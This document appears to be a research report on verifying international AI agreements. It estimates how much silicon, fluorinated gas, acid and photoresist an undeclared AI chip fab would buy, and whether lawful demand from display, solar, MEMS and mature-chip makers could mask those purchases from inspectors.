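# How ordinary demand from displays, solar cells, mature chips and MEMS could hide materials and tools diverted to an undeclared AI chip factory

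## What a chip factory buys and who else buys it

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips from blank disks of silicon. Arms-control researchers study fabs because most proposals for an international agreement on AI depend on counting and monitoring the chips that train AI systems, and new chips come only from fabs. Under such an agreement, each state would report the fabs on its territory. An undeclared fab, one that a state failed to report, could make AI chips that no inspector had counted.

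An undeclared fab would still have to buy silicon, gases, acids, machines and spare parts. Suppliers keep records of what they sell, so inspectors could in principle find the fab by following its purchases. But makers of televisions, solar panels, car sensors and ordinary chips buy many of the same things. Their lawful purchases are the background demand for each input. That demand could hide diversion, which means moving a material or tool from the lawful use its buyer stated to an undeclared one.

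### Making a chip

A chip starts as a small patch of a wafer, a thin disk of very pure silicon that is 300 mm across in modern fabs. The fab builds transistors on the wafer, then adds the metal wiring that connects them, layer by layer. Most layers go through the same loop of steps.

Deposition puts a thin film over the whole wafer. Often gases react on the hot surface and leave a solid behind; silane gas, for example, deposits silicon. To pattern the film, a machine coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and a lithography machine projects ultraviolet light onto the resist through a mask, a plate that carries that layer's pattern. A developer dissolves the resist where the light fell (or, with some resists, where it did not), leaving a stencil. Etching cuts the stencil's pattern into the film underneath, usually with a plasma, an electrically charged gas, of fluorine or chlorine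 compounds. The fab then strips off the leftover resist, cleans the wafer with acids, solvents and ultrapure water, and begins the next layer. Along the way, it also shoots atoms such as boron into the silicon to change how well it conducts, and polishes the surface flat so the next pattern lands in focus.

Advanced chips go through this loop more often and with far less room for error. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a count by the OECD, the research body of the richer economies, of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. The most advanced category is leading-edge logic, which covers processors made at roughly 7 nm and below, including AI chips. (The nanometer figure names a generation of process and no longer measures any one feature of the chip.) An AI chip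 also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, beside the processor, which are made on other production lines.

A chip factory needs a large building. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an online essay with a short primer on fabs, puts the cost of a cutting-edge fab at $10–25 billion and the construction time at two to four years. The fab holds hundreds or thousands of specialized machines, in air with at most 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or more per cubic foot.

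A fab's size is usually measured in wafer starts per month. The OECD uses this term for the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of which chips are on them or how many of those chips work, and converts every fab's capacity to 8-inch wafers. The reference fab here starts 10,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm in diameter. That is about 22,500 on the OECD's scale, because a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer.

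### The shopping list

A chip factory starts with wafers, and two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, are major suppliers. The gases it buys range from nitrogen, which it uses in enormous amounts to keep air away from the wafers, to specialty gases such as silane for depositing silicon and nitrogen trifluoride for cleaning deposition chambers. Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products are large sellers. The wet chemicals are mostly common ones (sulfuric acid, hydrofluoric acid, hydrogen peroxide, ammonia, alcohol) at unusually high purity. Photoresist is another specialty of Japanese firms, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu. Chemists design or choose each deposition precursor to leave a particular film. Tungsten hexafluoride, for instance, leaves tungsten. The remaining materials are masks and polishing slurries.

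A chip factory also buys tools, the machines for lithography, deposition, etching, implanting, polishing and inspection. It keeps buying spare parts for them because quartz and silicon carbide parts inside the chambers erode, seals fail and vacuum pumps wear out.

A fab buys most of its tools before it makes its first chip, so an inspector who misses a tool shipment may not get another chance for years. The fab needs deliveries of gas, acid and resist for as long as it runs, so an inspector who misses one can catch another the next month. However, individual tools are easier to trace because, unlike a tank of acid, they have serial numbers.

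Buyers of the same substance may also need different grades, which are the purity classes in which suppliers sell chemicals, gases and silicon. A solar plant and a leading-edge fab may both order hydrofluoric acid, but traces of metal that are harmless in a solar cell can ruin a processor.

### The other customers

A flat-panel display is a sheet of glass with a grid of thin transistors that switch the pixels on and off. Display makers deposit, pattern, etch and clean much as chipmakers do, but their sheets are up to about three meters wide and their patterns are much coarser.

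A solar cell turns light into electricity, usually in a slice of silicon. Manufacturers etch the slice in wet chemicals and deposit thin coatings on it, but they have little need for lithography because they generally print the metal contacts.

MEMS, or micro-electromechanical systems, are tiny sensors and moving parts made in silicon, such as the accelerometer that detects which way up a phone is. MEMS makers use the whole loop and etch more deeply than usual.

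Mature-node chips are made on older processes, usually 28 nm and above, and are widely used in cars, chargers and appliances. Making them involves the same basic steps as making leading-edge logic. The OECD gives the example of a power-management chip made on a 40 nm process, whose designer would have little use for another 40 nm line set up for radio chips. Neither of the main commercial fab databases consistently tracks such differences between lines at the same node. Knowing a mature fab's node and capacity is therefore not enough for an inspector to work out what it should be buying.

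These industries overlap enough that a single standard from the International Organization for Standardization, *Stationary source emissions* (2024), covers how to calculate greenhouse-gas emissions from semiconductor, MEMS, solar device and display manufacturing. The table below shows which kinds of input each industry shares with a leading-edge fab. Even when industries share an input, the grade and quantity can differ widely.

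| Input | Mature-node chips | MEMS | Displays | Solar cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Yes, 200 and 300 mm | Yes, mostly 150 and 200 mm | Glass instead, for most panels | Square wafers of lower purity |
| Deposition gases such as silane | Yes | Yes | Yes, in bulk | Yes, in bulk |
| Etching and chamber-cleaning gases | Yes | Yes, much of it for deep etching | Yes, in bulk | Some |
| Wet chemicals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at lower grades |
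| Photoresist | Yes, except the newest types | Older types | Display types | Rarely |
| Deposition precursors | Many of the same | Few | Few | Few, chiefly aluminum compounds |
| Lithography machines | Some of the same models | Older models | Different machines, for large glass sheets | Rarely |
| Deposition and etching machines | Many of the same | Some of the same | Different machines, for large glass sheets | Mostly different machines |
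| Spare parts | Yes | Yes | Pumps and valves | Pumps, valves and quartz tubes |

### Why anyone would watch the buyers

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how inspectors might check a state's account of its AI chips, mainly using methods with a precedent in nuclear arms control. A state could under-report what a declared fab makes, put undeclared machines in a declared fab, or run a fab it never declared. Baker proposed detecting undeclared fabs by using satellites and other national intelligence to spot construction, monitoring what fab suppliers sell, and holding challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspect site to settle whether it is a fab. Baker offered this as a hypothetical, "not a policy suggestion".

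The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set up a form of purchase tracking, a channel through which Iran had to notify the UN Security Council of a wide range of nuclear-related imports and get its approval. Baker counts this as the deal's one novel monitoring mechanism. The channel covered one country and a far narrower trade than the world market in chipmaking supplies.

Purchases may matter more for detecting undeclared chip production than they did for detecting uranium enrichment. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to weapons grade release distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Even with that advantage, the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites under its older safeguards. It learned of most of the undeclared sites it later investigated from intelligence agencies, and Baker presumes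 that monitoring supply chains is one of those agencies' strengths.

Other proposals differ mainly in which inputs they would track. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, requires only that other countries be able to detect each new fab, and suggests monitoring the supply chain for lithography equipment. AMC Insights (2026), a blog from an arms-control center at Uppsala University, proposes that an AI inspectorate track semiconductor export data, power-grid data and patterns in cloud use. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, would restrict access to critical equipment and to materials such as silicon wafers. They rate that measure's readiness as medium, meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice, and the readiness of monitoring for new fabs as high.

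*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list. It proposes an international register that sorts controlled items into tiers. The first tier covers lithography systems, inspection tools and design software. The second covers consumables and components, including tungsten hexafluoride, the silicon-bearing gas disilane, specialty photoresists, and quartz and silicon carbide chamber parts. Suppliers would declare transfers, and auditors would trace the goods much as American law requires companies to trace tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold from conflict zones. The list does not include estimates of how much of each item other industries buy.

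Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under one article, an international technical body would monitor AI chip plants and "key inputs to chip production", partly to stop unmonitored supply chains from forming. They argue that this is feasible because few companies or plants can supply key parts of the chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, most AI chips come from a process that perhaps two or three plants can run, two or three companies dominate HBM, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. They caution that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

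Scher and colleagues say monitoring should start with HBM, processor fabrication, the later assembly steps and EUV machines. Their list includes no gases, acids or wafers. The narrowness they describe is at the top of the supply chain, and it does not mean that a seller of hydrofluoric acid could tell an undeclared fab from a display plant.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closest to addressing this. Their catalog of verification methods includes tracking everything from raw materials to EUV machines to clean-room components. They rate the method's feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to three years to put in place, but say they have low confidence in most such ratings. They also say it is unclear whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and they leave the details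 to future work.

Whether ordinary demand could hide an undeclared fab's purchases is an open question. The answer depends largely on the diversion share, which is the fab's yearly use of an input divided by the background demand for it. If the fab would use a thousandth of the acid that everyone else buys, records of total acid sales will not reveal it. If it would use a third of some precursor, suppliers would probably notice. Each input has to be assessed separately, and for some, the small number of other customers matters more than the tonnage.

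### Whether a hidden fab is possible at all

This risk matters only if someone could build such a fab in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that covert fabs cannot currently produce frontier AI chips because the required size and complexity make them infeasible to build, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Scher and Thiergart similarly think that covertly building a chip supply chain seems very difficult, and that international rules plus whistleblower programs may be enough to catch an attempt.

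The claim is hard to dispute for a state that starts from nothing. A project that costs ten billion dollars or more and needs hundreds of specialized machines, along with the few people who can run them, would be hard to keep secret. But Koopmanschap and Barten state the claim without working through a case, in a paper they describe as deliberately broad. The claim is weakest for a country that already has a large chip industry, with its own engineers, suppliers and machines. Scher and colleagues set that case aside in their caveat about China.

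Koopmanschap and Barten also say that better AI methods would weaken their claim. Agreements of this kind set a compute threshold, the amount of calculation above which training an AI system breaks the rules. As methods improve, the same ability takes less calculation, so the threshold has to come down. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, four years would cut it about eightyfold, and a violator could then manage with fewer or worse chips.

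Settling for worse chips would help a covert fab more than settling for fewer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for any cluster equivalent to more than 16 NVIDIA H100 processors, and a single 300 mm wafer has room for several dozen processors of that size, so the number of chips is not what makes a covert fab difficult. A fab needs nearly the whole set of machines to finish even one wafer, and that requirement eases only if chips from older, simpler processes are good enough.

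Barnett names two other changes that would make the question matter more. The supply chain could become more diffuse, with more fabs and suppliers to watch. Someone could also develop a way to make AI chips without today's huge plants, but Barnett thinks this is unlikely soon because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

Another reason Koopmanschap and Barten give for not worrying about fabs first is that, at any given threshold, a hidden data center is smaller and easier to conceal than a hidden fab. They estimate that of some 20 million frontier AI chips in the world, on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search, and a cheat could use those. That seems right for the early years of an agreement. But Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at a few years and envisage a halt that could last decades. Hidden chips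 would fail over that time, and a state still set on cheating would need a source of new ones.

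## How much material a hidden AI chip factory would use

The number of chips the undeclared fab is meant to make determines how many wafers it needs, which roughly determines how much gas, acid and photoresist it uses in a year.

### From chips to wafers

A wafer is round, but the dies (the pieces of silicon that become chips) are rectangular, so some silicon at the rim goes to waste. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

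πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, and allows for the incomplete dies at the rim.

NVIDIA's H100 processor has a die of 814 mm². A 300 mm wafer has 86.8 times that area, and subtracting 23.4 to account for partial dies at the edge leaves about 63 dies. If the fab keeps the outer 3 mm of the wafer clear, the count falls to about 60.

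Only some of those dies will work. That share is the yield, and it is lower for big dies because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random with an average density D, the share of dies of area S with no defect is e^(−DS). *ECO-CHIP* (2023), a model of the carbon footprint of chips, uses densities from 0.07 to 0.3 defects per square centimeter. For a die the size of the H100, those densities give yields from 57 percent down to 9 percent. Real yields can be higher, because designers include spare circuits and can switch off a broken part of a die. A yield of 60 percent is therefore reasonable for a process that is running well.

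A fab without EUV machines, which print with 13.5 nm light, would probably have a lower yield. China cannot buy these machines, so its largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses DUV immersion lithography, which prints with 193 nm light through a layer of water. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5 nm process. It does not give the die size, which strongly affects yield. If the 20 percent figure is for a die the size of the H100, a die half that size would yield about 45 percent at the same defect density.

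At 60 percent yield, one million good H100-sized dies take about 26,000 wafers. At 20 percent, they take about 79,000.

### How many chips a violation would need

The reference fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year. It would make about 4.6 million good dies a year at 60 percent yield, or 1.5 million at 20 percent. The lower figure is close to the 1.6 million logic dies that, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, Huawei aims to have made in 2026. The higher figure is more than a fifth of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count in the world. Both figures cover only processors, not HBM.

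A violation could need far fewer chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale computing as using thousands of AI chips for several months. Five thousand chips would take about 130 wafers at 60 percent yield and 400 at 20 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out a deliberately hidden cluster equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The reference fab could supply the largest such cluster in 8 days at 60 percent yield, or 24 days at 20 percent.

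The reference fab is therefore much bigger than a single violation requires, so it may make the inspector's job look easier than it is. A fab a tenth of the size would still make about 150,000 good dies a year at the low yield, and it would buy roughly a tenth of the materials. It would need nearly the full set of machines, so a builder would have some reason to prefer the larger size but could still choose the smaller one.

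### Exposures, with and without EUV

Each pass through a lithography machine is an exposure, and the number of exposures determines most of the other work in a fab. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. On the dozen or so layers with the finest patterns, a DUV machine has to use multi-patterning, which means making two, three or four exposures where an EUV machine could make one.

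A fab can do this in two main ways. The simpler is to print and etch every other line of a dense pattern, then print and etch the lines in between. The other is to print a coarse set of lines, deposit a film on their sides and etch away the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each line. A second round turns each wall into two. This method needs fewer exposures but more deposition and etching, so counting exposures alone understates the extra work.

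A chip that takes 80 exposures with EUV would take 92 to 116 without it, or 15 to 45 percent more, if a dozen of its layers each needed one to three extra exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate a larger increase, to one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer, but they are counting time on immersion machines. Fabs print the coarser layers on simpler machines, so the extra exposures are a larger share of the immersion work than of the total.

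Evidence from imec, a Belgian chip research center, is consistent with this. Rolin (2022), in *The Environmental Footprint of Si Chip Manufacturing*, found that EUV requires fewer exposures and fewer deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement steps, which slows the growth in process steps from one generation to the next. imec (2024) shows the same effect in a comparison of processes from 14 nm to future generations.

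Neither presentation gives absolute quantities of material, though imec must have them. Rolin describes a virtual fab that tracks about 70 special gases, 50 chemicals, 20 minerals and 5 bulk gases. For each step, the model divides a machine's hourly material consumption by the number of wafers it processes per hour, then adds up the steps. This is the right method, but an outsider cannot repeat the calculation without the recipes. The main open alternative, Boyd's *Life-cycle Assessment of Semiconductors* (2009), lists materials per wafer for seven generations of logic chips, but it is old, and the newest generation it covers is 45 nm.

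### Electricity and water

The best public figures for a working advanced chipmaker come from TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*. The company used 34.7 kWh of energy and 153.3 liters of water for each mask layer (one patterned layer) on a 300 mm wafer. At that rate, a wafer with 80 layers would take about 2,800 kWh and 12 cubic meters of water.

These figures are averages over old and new processes, and they can be checked against TSMC's wafer capacity. Dividing the company's yearly electricity use by 34.7 kWh per layer gives about 830 million layers. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025) gives TSMC's capacity as more than 16 million wafers in 2024. The result is about 50 layers per wafer, which is plausible for a company that makes many older chips alongside its newest ones.

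Other estimates for electricity are somewhat lower. *ECO-CHIP* gives a range of 0.8 to 3.5 kWh per square centimeter, or about 570 to 2,500 kWh per wafer. TSMC's average also includes research buildings and fabs that are still starting up, which may explain part of the gap. A 2020 imec analysis found that a 2 nm wafer takes about 3.5 times as much electricity and 2.3 times as much ultrapure water as a wafer from the older 28 nm generation.

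Electricity use does not cleanly separate the two kinds of fab. An EUV machine draws about ten times as much power as an immersion machine, but it replaces several other steps. For the finest metal lines, imec calculated that EUV uses about as much electricity as fourfold patterning when the machine handles 110 wafers an hour. In another imec calculation, reported by Silicon Semiconductor, slowing an EUV machine by 20 percent adds more than 6 percent to the emissions from the electricity used per wafer. imec (2025) found that a complete 7 nm process uses significantly less energy with EUV than without it.

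The reference fab would draw 34 to 38 MW on average with EUV, and perhaps as much as 55 MW without it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW. Satellites can usually find a data center of that size, and the fab would need several times as much power.

### Fluorinated gases

Few companies publish how much fluorinated etching and cleaning gas they buy, but many publish how much they emit, because these are greenhouse gases. Estimating purchases from emissions means correcting for the fact that some of the gas reacts inside the machine and abatement equipment destroys most of what comes out.

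TSMC emitted fluorinated gases equivalent to about 1.4 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2025, and says its equipment removed 96 percent of such emissions. Before this removal, the gas leaving its machines was therefore equivalent to about 34 million tons, or 3.3 tons for each 80-layer wafer. These estimates would be a fifth lower if the removal rate were 95 percent, and a third higher if it were 97 percent.

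The other correction depends on the gas, because the share that leaves the machine unreacted varies. The US Environmental Protection Agency's emissions rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives this share for 300 mm machines as 68 percent for carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄) in etching and 20 percent for nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃) when the cleaning plasma forms inside the chamber. Many newer machines form the plasma outside the chamber, and then only around 2 percent of the NF₃ typically escapes. A fab with these machines could therefore be using ten times as much NF₃ for the same emissions.

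If all of TSMC's fluorinated emissions were CF₄, each wafer would use about 0.7 kg of it. If they were all NF₃ from the newer cleaning method, each wafer would use more than 9 kg. The emissions are actually a mixture, and imec names both gases as leading sources of emissions from etching. If we guess that CF₄ accounts for nine-tenths of the warming effect and NF₃ from the newer method for one-tenth, a wafer would use about 0.6 kg of CF₄ and 1 kg of NF₃. If NF₃ accounted for half the warming effect, the amount per wafer could be from 0.5 to 5 kg, depending on how the fab cleans its chambers. This estimate also leaves out etching gases that cause little warming, such as chlorine.

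A published model gives much larger numbers, but they are hard to trust. *ForgetMeNot* (Basu Roy, Kanakagiri and colleagues, 2025) estimates gas use per square millimeter for each etching and cleaning step. Scaled to a whole 300 mm wafer at 7 nm with EUV, its figures give about 8 kg of etching gas and 3.6 kg of cleaning gas. But the paper multiplies by the area of a single die and labels the result as use per wafer, which would make the etching figure about 65 grams. It also assumes 150 mm wafers and only about 20 etching steps for a 14 nm processor, far too few for a modern chip. The paper reports matching measured fab emissions to within 5 percent, but this gives little reassurance because two readings of the same formula differ more than a hundredfold.

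Basu Roy and colleagues' comparison of EUV and DUV lithography is more useful. They assume that EUV cuts gas use by a fifth, so a DUV-only fab would use 1.25 times as much gas per wafer. This 25 percent increase is within the 15 to 45 percent range for the increase in exposures, and the 1.25 factor is used below for both gases and acid.

### Acid, photoresist and test wafers

Public figures are even scarcer for hydrofluoric acid, which fabs use to strip oxide and clean wafers. imec estimates that wet processing accounts for about half of all chemical use on a 2 nm wafer, but does not say how much of that is hydrofluoric acid. The back side of a 28 nm wafer alone can go through 46 cleans. If an advanced wafer goes through 150 steps with the acid, and each step uses a liter diluted to half a percent, the wafer needs 0.75 kg of pure acid, or about 1.5 kg of the 49 percent solution that fabs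 commonly buy. The real figure could easily be three times as high or a third as high.

Photoresist use is easier to bound because a machine spins a small dose onto the wafer for each exposure. At 1 to 3 milliliters per dose, a wafer that needs 80 exposures uses 80 to 240 milliliters. Nearly all of it flies off the edge, and a finished film 100 nm thick contains less than 0.01 milliliters.

Fabs also run test wafers, which carry no chips for sale, to check machines and fill empty slots in furnaces. Many of these wafers are cleaned and reused. One new test wafer for every four production wafers is a reasonable assumption for a fab running steadily, but a fab starting up would need more. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so a year of production wafers weighs only 15 tons.

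### The yearly totals

The table gives a working figure for each input, with a range in parentheses where a single number would be misleading. The yearly columns are for 120,000 wafers.

| Input | EUV fab, per wafer | DUV-only fab, per wafer | EUV fab, per year | DUV-only fab, per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 80 | 92–116 | 9.6 million | 11–14 million | Fedasiuk and Torres |
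| Photoresist | 0.16 L (0.08–0.24) | 0.21 L (0.09–0.35) | 19,000 L | 25,000 L | Assumed dose |
| NF₃ | 1 kg (0.5–5) | 1.25 kg (0.6–6) | 120 t | 150 t | TSMC emissions, worked backward |
| Fluorinated etching gases | 0.6 kg (0.3–2) | 0.75 kg (0.4–2.5) | 70 t | 90 t | TSMC emissions, worked backward |
| Hydrofluoric acid, 49% | 1.5 kg (0.5–5) | 1.9 kg (0.6–6) | 180 t | 225 t | Assumed recipe |
| New test wafers | 0.25 (0.1–0.5) | 0.25 (0.1–0.5) | 30,000 | 30,000 | Assumed ratio |
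| Water | 10–12 m³ | 11–18 m³ | 1.2–1.5 million m³ | 1.4–2.1 million m³ | TSMC average per layer |
| Electricity | 2,500–2,800 kWh | 2,800–4,000 kWh | 300–330 GWh | 330–480 GWh | TSMC and *ECO-CHIP* |

If the two fabs process the same number of wafers, they look much alike from the outside. The DUV-only fab buys perhaps a quarter more gas and acid, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. At 20 percent yield, however, it makes only a third as many good chips as the other fab.

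The gap is much wider if both fabs make the same number of good chips. For one million good dies, the EUV fab would use about 26 tons of NF₃ and 39 tons of hydrofluoric acid solution, while the DUV-only fab would use about 98 tons and 148 tons. Most of that gap comes from yield, which usually improves with practice. If the DUV-only fab reached a 40 percent yield, its consumption per good chip would halve.

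The gap may be narrower than this. Fedasiuk and Torres also report that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's. If SMIC got a third as many good chips from each wafer, each good chip should cost about three times as much. Either the cost figure is per wafer, or 20 percent is the bottom of a range rather than a typical result.

Chip design also affects how much material the factory would need. At the defect density that gives a 20 percent yield on H100-sized dies, dies half that size would give about two and a half times as much working silicon per wafer. A violator could therefore use far fewer wafers by joining two small dies in one package, though this takes extra work.

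The wafer and exposure counts are the most reliable numbers in the table, and the electricity and water estimates are probably right to within a factor of two. The EUV fab could use anywhere from 60 to 600 tons of NF₃ a year, and the estimate for hydrofluoric acid is at least as uncertain. Errors that large matter mainly for inputs with small markets.

An undeclared fab would also be new, and new fabs use resources less efficiently. TSMC says that its newly built fabs, several of them not yet in production, used about a fifth of its tap water in 2025. Without them, its water use per wafer layer would have been 122.3 liters instead of 153.3. TSMC's 3 nm process made 50 percent more wafer layers per unit of electricity in its second year of volume production than in its first. Relative to the chips it made, an undeclared fab's purchases might therefore stand out most in its first year or two.

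## How much diversion total demand can hide

This section starts with wafers because the estimate of how many a hidden fab would use is fairly reliable and the industry publishes how many it sells.

### The diversion share for wafers

Wafers come in several diameters, so their makers report sales by area, in millions of square inches (MSI). A 300 mm wafer has an area of 109.6 square inches, so the reference fab's 120,000 wafers a year total about 13 MSI. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, puts worldwide shipments of wafers for chips at 12,973 MSI in 2025. The diversion share is therefore about 0.1 percent, or 0.13 percent with the 30,000 new test wafers included.

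Shipments grew by 5.8 percent in 2025, or about 711 MSI, which is about 54 times what the reference fab would use.

Quarterly figures vary even more. The reference fab would use 3.3 MSI a quarter. The table compares that with the changes in SEMI's April 2026 report, SEMI's July 2026 report and, for the newest quarter, Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026).

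| Quarter | Shipments (MSI) | Change from previous quarter (MSI) | The same change in reference fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 2,896 | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 3,327 | +431 | 131 |
| Q3 2025 | 3,313 | −14 | 4 |
| Q4 2025 | 3,437 | +124 | 38 |
| Q1 2026 | 3,275 | −162 | 49 |
| Q2 2026 | 3,573 | +298 | 91 |
| Q3 2026 | 3,756 | +183 | 56 |

Even in the calmest quarter, shipments changed by the amount four reference fabs would use. Some of the change between quarters is seasonal, which an inspector could allow for by comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Measured that way, shipments rose by 13.1, 7.4 and 13.4 percent in the first three quarters of 2026. The 6-point difference between the last two rates equals what about 60 reference fabs would use.

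A narrower total would make diversion slightly easier to detect. SEMI's announced totals do not separate 300 mm wafers from smaller ones, or one country from another. Even if 300 mm wafers made up only half the area shipped, the diverted share would be 0.2 percent. For scale within one country, TSMC alone had capacity for more than 16 million wafers in 2024, and the reference fab would use less than 0.8 percent of that number.

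### The smallest diversion an inspector could detect

An inspector who sees only a total has to work out what the total should have been, perhaps from chip sales or past purchases. That estimate will be somewhat wrong even if nobody cheats. A standard formula from statistics gives the smallest diversion that an inspector could reliably tell apart from an ordinary error:

smallest detectable diversion = (z for the false-alarm rate + z for the detection rate) × forecast error × demand

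Demand here means the lawful purchases expected for the year. The forecast error is the standard deviation of the inspector's errors in forecasting those purchases, as a percentage of demand. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true figure falls within one standard deviation of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

The two z values are numbers of standard deviations. One depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest years in which the inspector raises an alarm, and is 1.64 for a rate of 5 percent. The other depends on the detection rate, which is the share of cheating years in which the inspector raises an alarm, and is 1.28 for a rate of 90 percent.

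Suppose the forecast error has a standard deviation of 2 percent, which is 259 MSI on the 2025 total. The inspector sets the alarm at 1.64 times that, or 427 MSI above the estimate, because honest purchases will exceed the estimate by that much only one year in twenty. A diversion of exactly 427 MSI would trigger the alarm only half the time, since honest purchases are as likely to fall below the estimate as above it. To be caught nine times in ten, the diversion would have to be another 1.28 standard deviations larger, or 333 MSI, for a total of about 759 MSI. That is 5.9 percent of demand, or as much as about 58 reference fabs use.

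Even at a 20 percent yield, 58 reference fabs would make about 87 million working processors a year, more than four times Koopmanschap and Barten's count of the world's frontier AI chips.

In a year with no diversion, the chance of an alarm is 5 percent. One running reference fab would raise it only to about 5.5 percent.

Even under looser standards that allow false alarms in one year out of five and require catching only half of all diversions, an inspector would miss anything much smaller than 17 reference fabs. To detect one fab under the original standards, the inspector would need to predict world demand to within about 0.035 percent, or roughly 41,000 wafers in a market equivalent to 118 million.

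Forecasts of wafer demand are not nearly that accurate. SEMI prepares its yearly forecast with input from wafer makers, who should know the market best. SEMI's *Global Silicon Wafer Shipments Projected to Set New Record in 2022* (2022) forecast 14,600 MSI for 2023. In October 2023, SEMI's *Global Silicon Wafer Shipment Growth to Bounce Back in 2024* (2023) put the figure at 12,512 MSI, 14 percent lower. The difference would supply about 159 reference fabs for a year.

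A later forecast was closer. SEMI's *Global Silicon Wafer Shipments to Remain Soft in 2024* (October 2024) forecast 13,328 MSI for 2025. SEMI's October 2025 forecast for the same year was 12,824 MSI, about 4 percent lower. If 4 percent were the typical error, the smallest detectable diversion would be about 115 reference fabs.

These comparisons are a bit unfair to inspectors, who can wait until the year is over and use what is then known about chip production instead of a forecast. The 2 percent figure assumes that this hindsight cuts the error to half the smaller of SEMI's two forecast errors. Hindsight might cut it further, but the error would have to be almost sixty times smaller than that to reveal one fab.

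### Why waiting helps less than expected

A hidden fab needs wafers every year, while an inspector's estimates should be too high in some years and too low in others. Averaging over several years ought to cancel some of the error and leave the diversion visible.

If each year's error were independent of the others, averaging over n years would divide the typical error by the square root of n. Four years of data would halve the smallest detectable diversion, from 58 reference fabs to 29. Detecting a diversion the size of one reference fab would take about 3,300 years of data.

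In practice, it would be worse than that, because a mistake about the state of the market tends to last. Compared with SEMI's own later estimates, its November 2022 forecast was too high for each of the next three years, by 14 percent of the forecast value for 2023 and 22 percent for both 2024 and 2025. The average error over the three years was about 19 percent, which is worse than the error for the first year alone.

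Statisticians describe this with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. If every pair of years has the same correlation, the typical error of an n-year average is:

one-year error × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first remains. With a correlation of 0.5, ten years of data would reduce the smallest detectable diversion from 58 reference fabs to 43, and no amount of further data would bring it below 41.

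Diverted purchases can also become part of the baseline, the level of purchases that inspectors treat as normal. Inspectors would probably estimate this year's demand partly from last year's. If a hidden fab bought 13 MSI in both years, its purchases would already be in the baseline and inspectors would see no increase. The diversion adds to growth only while the fab is starting up, so inspectors who began keeping records after that would have no year without diversion to compare with.

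A baseline calculated from something other than past purchases, such as the number of chips that declared factories make, would not include past diversion in this way. But it would have its own errors, which could also persist from year to year.

### Where the errors come from

The business cycle is the largest source of error in the wafer figures. Chipmakers order heavily in a boom and cut back when sales slow. SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2022* (2023) puts 2022 shipments at 14,713 million square inches. Shipments then fell for two years. SEMI's commentary on 2025 says makers of older kinds of chips were still coming out of a long period of using up stock, while demand for AI chips was strong. An inspector would have to predict both trends to get the total right.

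Stocks make diversion harder to detect because a company can buy a wafer in one year and use it in another. If the world's chipmakers added one week's supply to their stocks, they would buy about 249 million square inches more than they used, enough to supply 19 reference fabs for a year.

Companies have a lawful reason to stockpile when they expect new export controls. A chipmaker that starts 100,000 wafers a month and adds two months' supply to its stock will order 200,000 extra wafers. That is more than the reference fab uses in a year, and the order would look much the same whether the wafers went to a warehouse or to an undeclared fab. An inspector could find out which by counting the wafers in the warehouse, but not from total sales.

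New factories also change baseline demand. SEMI's database of 300 mm fabs lists 404 facilities and lines, with 9 new projects and 198 updates since the previous edition. Each new fab orders wafers and chemicals for testing before it sells many chips, so its purchases look much like those of an undeclared fab that is starting up.

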